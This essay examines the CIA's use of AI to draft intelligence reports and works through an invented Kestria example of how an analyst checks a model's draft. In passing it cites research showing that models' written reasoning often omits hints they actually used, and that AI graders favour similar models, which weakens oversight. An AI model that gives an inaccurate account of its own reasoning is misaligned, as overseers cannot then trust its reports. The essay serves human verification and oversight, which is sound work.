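At a Washington conference held by the policy group SCSP on 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis announced that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. ODNI's rules on AI-made content were almost fifteen months old by then. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis also said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, including language translation and the processing of large datasets.

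Ellis expects every platform the agency's analysts use to have AI "coworkers", a classified version of generative AI, within a couple of years. The coworkers would draft key judgments (the main conclusions at the front of an assessment), edit for clarity, and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Within a decade, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents.

Ellis said the coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts", and that people would make the key decisions. But drafting a key judgment means choosing which conclusion to present and how likely to call it, so an analyst who only edits the draft has left part of the thinking to the software.

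### What is known about the report

Public accounts disagree about how involved people were in the first report. Ellis revealed an "autonomous" report, according to Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), a repost of Politico's story. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written without human involvement. SCSP, which hosted the conference, calls it "AI-assisted" in *AI+Intelligence Summit*. Depending on which account is right, an analyst may have spent a day correcting the report, or it might have gone out unread.

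One attendee's account, Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), calls the CIA's AI-written report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the part of the agency that recruits and runs spies. No other account mentions the directorate. If the attendee is right, the report may have been a standard source report that the software produced from an officer's notes, not an assessment. Producing one is a much smaller step than judging what a foreign government will do.

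None of these accounts gives the report's subject, its readers, the model that wrote it or the checks it went through. They also don't mention whether it carried the notice that ICD 505 normally requires. Even a full description of one report could not show how often such reports are wrong.

### Smart risks and late corrections

In a speech on 30 June, the CIA's director argued that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology, because none exists, and would instead "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*). He said that buying a technology for the whole agency and assessing its security often took three years or more, by which time it was out of date. The CIA now aims to complete most purchases within six months. Ratcliffe also said that good intelligence would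 always need good judgment, and that only people can decide which path to follow.

Fixing mistakes as they appear works well when they are obvious, as when a translation program crashes. Errors in analysis are harder to notice, as the disagreement over the origin of COVID-19 shows. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 AI-drafted reports and 50 contain a serious error. If later events expose one error in ten, the agency learns of five and may conclude that only 0.5% of its reports are bad. If it instead checks 100 randomly chosen reports thoroughly, it will also find about five errors, but can estimate the rate at roughly 5%.

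Later news has been about the agency's staff and organisation. Ellis said on 8 September that the CIA needs a more technology-focused workforce, MeriTalk reported. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* describes a reorganised technology directorate that is standardising data across the agency. Standardisation could help with checking, because a program can link a statement to a report reliably only if every report has a stable identifier.

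### The case for changing faster

Some people who have worked in intelligence think the agencies are moving too slowly. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that generative AI has increased the pressure for radical change in how agencies meet their customers' demands. The essay, one of three on the subject that the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published in September 2026, proposes new investments and policies and warns that without change the intelligence community could become obsolete before it notices.

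A fast assessment with modest checks could be safer than a thoroughly checked one that arrives after the decision. A policymaker with a question about a foreign port can already get an answer from a commercial chatbot in a minute. If the agency's assessment takes two weeks, the policymaker may act on the chatbot's answer, which nobody has checked and which draws on no secret reporting.

At the SCSP conference, former CIA executive Bruce Frost said AI helps analysts provide credible assessments sooner. Wayne McCool, also a former CIA executive, thought the real measure of success was how much of the available reporting an analyst can take into account. Both men had recently retired, and Frost, according to SCSP, had become a vice president at Rhombus Power, a company that works on AI for intelligence. McCool also wanted analysts to experiment widely without letting unrefined output reach policymakers.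 That is sensible, because analysts can learn a great deal about a tool's mistakes from drafts that nobody will act on.

A more radical proposal is to replace the summary report with a searchable log of the analysis. Analysts consider several explanations and weigh the biases of their sources, but the finished report leaves out most of that work. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that AI makes it practical to record every step. Such a log could have helped the CIA reviewers who spent weeks on the Russia assessment. However, a language model can also write a convincing log of reasoning that had little to do with its answer.

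*Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes that teams of people and machines collect, analyse and disseminate at the same time, rather than in the traditional sequence. This would suit a fast-moving war, but it would also remove the pause between draft and delivery in which someone can check the sources. The essay also proposes that these teams help shape how adversaries behave. In *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?*, Russo (2026) objects that this risks blurring the line between analysis and advocacy. Birmingham's police commanders had a similar conflict of interest when they planned an operation and also wrote the intelligence that supported it.

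The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence at the Speed of Relevance* argues that agencies are limited by what people can prioritise, interpret and act on in time, and so disputes the assumption that better models and faster processing will solve the core problems.

### The case for new safeguards

In the CIA's journal in June 2026, a researcher at National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, argued for caution. The researcher wrote that earlier technology mostly provided more data or sped up collection and left the reasoning to people, but that generative AI takes part in the reasoning. It can frame the problem and suggest options before anyone has reached a conclusion, and again at every later stage.

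An analyst can look up whether a football match took place, but it is harder to notice that a model has framed a question too narrowly, because nothing looks wrong. The essay also warns that AI may push analysts towards mainstream interpretations, and that analysts may give fluent, confident prose too much weight, particularly when they are short of time. Edmondson raised a related concern in September about digital platforms in general, arguing that tradecraft has to account for their "selection effects", the way they favour some kinds of judgment over others.

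The two sides disagree about whether AI will lead to more mentoring of young analysts. In SCSP's account of the CIA's plans, AI takes over routine sifting so that officers have more time for mentoring. The university researcher expects less mentoring, because a junior analyst who gets help from a model has fewer of the exchanges with a senior colleague that teach judgment. Both could be right in different offices. An agency could check fairly easily by counting the hours that senior analysts spend on junior colleagues' drafts before and after it introduces the AI coworkers.

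The June essay makes five proposals:

1. Show which parts of a product came from AI and which from people, and describe the prompts.
2. Require dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured techniques.
3. Use several AI models together with human judgment, so that they don't all lead analysts to the same answer.
4. Train analysts to recognise the limits of AI, including invented facts, bias and overconfidence.
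5. Keep audit logs, add validation steps and review cases in which AI-derived judgments went wrong.

The fifth proposal would probably do the most good, since the other four depend on knowing where the tools fail. The second is the least certain to help, because experiments with the analysis of competing hypotheses have given mixed results. The first goes further than ICD 505, which doesn't require a notice to identify which parts came from AI.

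### Whether to amend ICD 203

Agencies could adopt most of these proposals by themselves, but ODNI could make them binding by adding them to ICD 203. Much of the directive already applies to AI-written analysis. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their "sources, data and methods", and a language model can reasonably be treated as a method. It also requires them to label assumptions, which would include those made by a program.

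ICD 203 still leaves two gaps. It requires analysts to explain how a judgment has changed since earlier reports, but this rule was written with new evidence or new thinking in mind. When a model drafts the report, a judgment can move from "likely" to "roughly even chance" because the agency installed a new version of the software, and a reader would assume that something had happened abroad. The directive also doesn't require analysts to record their own judgment before they see the model's.

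There is a decent argument for leaving the text of ICD 203 alone. It has lasted since 2007 with one major revision, partly because it describes good reasoning without naming particular tools. Rules about prompts and model versions belong in a standard that ODNI can update every year, like the one on citing open sources. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* calls on agencies to modernise their tradecraft and compete on methodological rigour while others compete on speed. ODNI could do that with two short additions to ICD 203, one on changes of model and one on recording a first judgment, and put the rest in guidance.

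### A key judgment to check

Whatever the rules become, someone will have to decide whether a machine-drafted judgment is good enough to send. In the invented example below, a manager asks a language model when the country of Kestria will close the Dovan Strait and gives it access to five reports.

| Report | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Intercept, 3 May | Navy headquarters cancels leave until 30 June |
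| **B** | Satellite image, 6 May | Two missile batteries at a coastal base |
| **C** | Agent, 9 May | A deputy minister said the president was "tired of waiting" for talks on transit fees |
| **D** | Allied service, 11 May | The president is losing patience over transit fees |
| **E** | Transport ministry, 12 May | A naval exercise will take place in the strait from 10 to 20 June |

The model writes:

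> Kestria will likely close the Dovan Strait to foreign tankers by 30 June to force talks on transit fees. This spring it moved missile batteries to the coast (B) and cancelled naval leave (A). Two sources report that the president is losing patience (C, D).

The paragraph is clear, puts the main message first, uses an approved probability word and cites four reports, so a busy reviewer would probably pass it.

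### Tracing each claim to its source

The analyst first opens the four cited reports. Report A matches the draft. Report B, an image of the base, shows the batteries but not when they arrived. The previous image is eight months old and shows the base empty, so the draft's "this spring" is a guess. Reports C and D both support the statement about the president's patience, but the analyst telephones the allied service and learns that both are based on the same remark by a deputy minister, so the draft has only one source for that statement, not the two it claims.

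The first three checks take a few minutes, and the telephone call may take a day. Links alone would not have revealed the repetition, since both links work and both reports contain the claim.

Tests from 2025 suggest that this step is worth the time. For *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu and colleagues asked seven language models 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of the answers. Even GPT-4o with web search, the best-equipped system, made statements that its sources didn't support about 30% of the time. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study for the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 broadcasters examined about 3,000 answers to news questions and found serious sourcing problems in 31%. Copilot, which invented the West Ham match,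 was one of the four assistants in the study.

The models in those studies are now old, and the CIA's drafting system may do far better with a closed set of well-organised files. But even a low error rate can make an error likely somewhere in a long report. If each statement has a 2% chance of lacking support and a report contains 50 statements, the chance that at least one lacks support is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. A reviewer who checked a sample of ten statements would often miss it.

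Tracing also cannot show whether a source is accurate, however good the citations are, because it only compares the draft with the source. The Iraq estimate's claims about mobile laboratories would have passed, since Curveball had made them. Nor can tracing find a report that the model left out, such as E, because nothing in the draft points to it.

### Separating evidence from inference

Next the analyst marks each part of the draft as either reported by a source or inferred by the model. Sources reported the leave and the batteries. The model inferred the motive, "to force talks on transit fees," by connecting the president's impatience to the military activity. No report mentions a plan to close the strait. The draft nevertheless presents the motive in the same flat tone as the missiles.

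This check takes about ten minutes and catches a common fault, which is presenting an assumption as reporting. The analyst can keep a reasonable inference as long as the reader can tell it is an inference.

An assumption in the question is much easier to miss. The manager asked the model *when* Kestria would close the strait, so its draft was based on the assumption that Kestria would. An analyst who reads only the draft cannot see how the question was worded, which is one reason to keep the prompt with the draft.

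### Testing the probability word

"Likely" means a 55–80% chance under ICD 203. To test whether a closure is likely, the analyst looks for earlier cases. Suppose Kestria has cancelled naval leave and stationed missiles on this coast ten times, and two of those episodes ended with a closure. The chance of a closure is then about 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, before the analyst considers the deputy minister's remark.

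The remark should raise that figure. Suppose the analyst thinks a deputy minister would be three times as likely to say this if the president were planning a closure as if he were not. The odds then triple from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. That is near the top of the range labeled "unlikely" in ICD 203.

If the analyst had treated C and D as independent, the odds would have tripled twice, to 9 to 4, or 69%, which is well within the range for "likely". Counting the same remark twice would therefore give about the same answer as the model's. The model didn't necessarily make that mistake, because a language model may not work through the odds, but "likely" would be justified only with a second source, which the analyst doesn't have.

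The calculation relies on only ten cases and on the analyst's opinion that the factor is three. With a factor of two the answer would be 33%, and with four it would be 50%. This kind of calculation can expose a word that the evidence cannot support, but it can't show that 43% is correct. Only a record of many similar forecasts could show whether the analyst or the model tends to be overconfident.

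### Looking for what the model left out

The analyst now asks what else could explain the same facts, preferably after putting the draft aside. Report E gives notice of a naval exercise in June, which would explain the cancelled leave and quite possibly the missiles. The model had access to this notice but did not use it, perhaps because it was asked about a closure.

An exercise could also be cover for a closure, so the analyst goes back to the ten earlier cases. In eight of them the ministry had announced an exercise beforehand, and one of those eight ended with a closure, which lowers the starting odds of a closure to 1 to 7.

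| Starting point | C and D counted as two sources | C and D counted as one |
|---|---|---|
| **All ten earlier cases** | 69%, likely | 43%, unlikely |
| **Eight cases with an announced exercise** | 56%, likely | 30%, unlikely |

With the correct number of sources and the exercise included, the estimate falls to 30%. It stays within the "unlikely" band if the analyst changes the factor of three to two, which gives 22%, or to four, which gives 36%.

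Asking the model for alternative explanations is often useful, and within seconds it could list an exercise, a bluff or a domestic power struggle. But a long list can give the false impression that it is complete, and a model given only the reports a search program selected can't identify any that the program missed. The analyst should therefore also search the files by hand, using terms that fit the rival explanation. Even a hand search won't reveal an explanation nobody has thought of, or a deception for which Kestria has prepared consistent evidence.

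The alternatives also suggest what to collect next. The exercise ends on 20 June, but the leave order runs until 30 June. If the batteries are still in place on 25 June, the exercise no longer explains their presence well.

### Running the model again

The analyst can also give the model the same five reports several times and see whether its judgment holds. Suppose the manager's original question produces "likely" in nine drafts out of ten, while a neutral question, "What will Kestria probably do in the strait by 30 June, and why?", produces it in three out of ten. The wording of the question evidently had a large effect on the judgment. The share of drafts directly measures only the model's stability, so three out of ten does not mean a 30% chance of closure.

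Some variation in a language model's answers is normal even when the prompt is identical. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the company Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, Horace He sent a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, using the setting that is meant to remove randomness. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. The answers varied because a server handles requests in groups, and the size of the group slightly changes the arithmetic. After his team changed the software to prevent this, all 1,000 responses matched.

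An agency that controls its own servers can make a model repeatable, which helps an investigator reproduce a draft. Repeatability doesn't make the draft more accurate, and it hides how much the model's answers might otherwise vary, because rerunning the same prompt always gives the same answer. A better test is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the phrasing of the prompt or the order of the reports.

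Two or three reruns are too few to show that a model's judgment is consistent. If a model reaches a different judgment one time in five, there is a 33% chance that five runs will all give its usual answer (0.8⁵), and an 11% chance that ten will. Rerunning the model also will not reveal a mistake it makes every time.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The draft puts the evidence about missiles and leave first, as if it were the main grounds for the judgment. Many models will also produce pages of reasoning on request. Even if that reasoning holds up when checked, it may not be enough to justify accepting the conclusion.

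*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested how far such reasoning can be trusted. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that pointed to one answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, it had presumably used the hint, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but an agency should not assume that a tidy chain of reasoning describes how the model reached its answer.

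Removing evidence is a more direct test. If the analyst deletes the satellite image and the model still writes "likely", the image mattered less to the judgment than the draft suggests. Deleting only C might change nothing, because D contains the same remark, so the analyst has to delete both to test it. If that turns "likely" into "unlikely" in most runs, the judgment depends mainly on one deputy minister's comment, which the draft mentions last.

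This test also has limits. It shows which reports affect the model's answer but not why, and it can't remove what the model learned in training. If thousands of news articles have described Kestria as aggressive, the model may lean towards a closure whatever the five reports contain.

### Asking a second model

Checking a report with a second model from another company is the closest thing to a quick second opinion. The CIA will probably have one available, since Ellis wants several suppliers so that "the whims of a single company" can't limit the agency's use of AI, according to Government Executive. The June proposals also call for several models.

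The comparison is most useful when the two models disagree. If the second model writes "unlikely" and cites the exercise, the analyst has found report E without a search. Agreement is harder to interpret, because it depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong about 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong 1% of the time, and the answers they agree on are wrong about 1.2% of the time. If each model's mistakes coincide with the other's half the time, both are wrong 5% of the time, and the answers they agree on are wrong 5.6% of the time. That is still better than the 10% error rate of one model alone, but it is nearly five times the rate an analyst would expect if they assumed the mistakes were unrelated.

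Real models do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. An agency that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get a less independent second opinion than it hoped for.

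The models can also make the same mistake because they read the same files. In the Kestria case, neither could detect that D repeats C, since nothing in D reveals it. Only the telephone call to the allied service fixes this problem. Without it, both models might count two sources and write "likely", which would reassure the analyst. The teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* accepted wrong answers far more often when two AI systems agreed on them.

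After all the checks, the analyst might send:

> Kestria is unlikely to close the Dovan Strait to foreign tankers by 30 June. Cancelled naval leave and two missile batteries on the coast are consistent with an exercise announced for 10–20 June. A deputy minister has described the president as impatient over transit fees, but there are no reports of a plan to close the strait. The exercise could be cover for a closure, and a closure would be more likely if the batteries stayed after it ended.

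Apart from the wait for the allied service, the check might take an analyst three hours, while the model wrote the original in a few seconds. At that rate, an analyst can check two or three judgments a day, however fast the software drafts them. An agency that wants ten times as many reports therefore has to hire more checkers, check less, or reserve the full procedure for judgments that could lead someone to act.

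### Letting a model grade the draft

Under Ellis's plan, the CIA's AI coworkers are also supposed to compare drafts with tradecraft standards, which offers a fourth way to check reports. A good automatic grader would be valuable because human raters agree poorly about a report's quality unless at least three of them score it, and few offices can spare three people for every draft.

A model can do part of this job very well. It can find every probability word that isn't on the ICD 203 list, and sentences that combine a confidence level with a likelihood, a mistake that human reviewers let through in the COVID-19 report. It can also compare a statement with its source. When Wu and colleagues used a language model for this, it agreed with a panel of doctors about 88% of the time. A model with that level of agreement could sort statements for a person to review, but an agency couldn't safely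 leave the decision to it.

Grading a whole judgment is harder. A grader given only the first Kestria draft would find sources, an approved probability word and a clear main message. It could not detect that D repeats C or that an exercise was due. At best, it could flag that the draft mentions no alternative.

Running the grader three times is also no substitute for three raters, because runs of one model are likely to share its harshness or leniency, and averaging them doesn't cancel it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a 2025 paper by Goel and colleagues, found that models used as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. If the CIA bought its drafter and its grader from the same company, the grader might well overlook the faults the drafter tends to produce.

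Automatic rewriting makes the problem worse. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 20% of drafts that have a certain fault, and the drafting program revises and resubmits each draft that fails. If every attempt still has the fault and an independent 20% chance of passing, 67% of faulty drafts will reach the analyst within five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵), even though the grader is as strict as before. An agency should at least record how many attempts each draft needed.

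Someone must also decide which reports the grader should treat as good or bad examples. In February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 CIA products from the past decade. The agency said they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations (CIA, 2026). A presidential advisory board had picked them out of hundreds, and an internal review under Ellis reached the same conclusion. In *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, Stabile (2026) examined one of the 19, on women's role in white supremacist violence, and argued that its analysis was strong. The editor's note introducing his article calls the retractions another sign of the administration's effort to politicise intelligence.

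Nobody has reported that the CIA will train a grader on those 19 products. If it did, the grader might learn to detect real faults in sourcing and argument, but it might also learn to mark down every draft on certain subjects. That could discourage work on those subjects without any analyst seeing an order to avoid them. An agency could test for this by changing only the country or political movement discussed in sound reports and checking whether the scores change.

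The same approach can test the grader's accuracy. An agency could take 100 finished reports that several experienced analysts have checked, plant one serious error in half of them, such as a dropped "not" or a repeated source, and mix them up. The share of planted errors the grader finds would show how much it misses, and its false alarms on the clean reports would show how much time it wastes. Giving the same 100 reports to analysts, some with the grader's comments and some without, would show whether the grader helps them. It might not, because an analyst who sees a pass mark may read less carefully than one who sees no mark.
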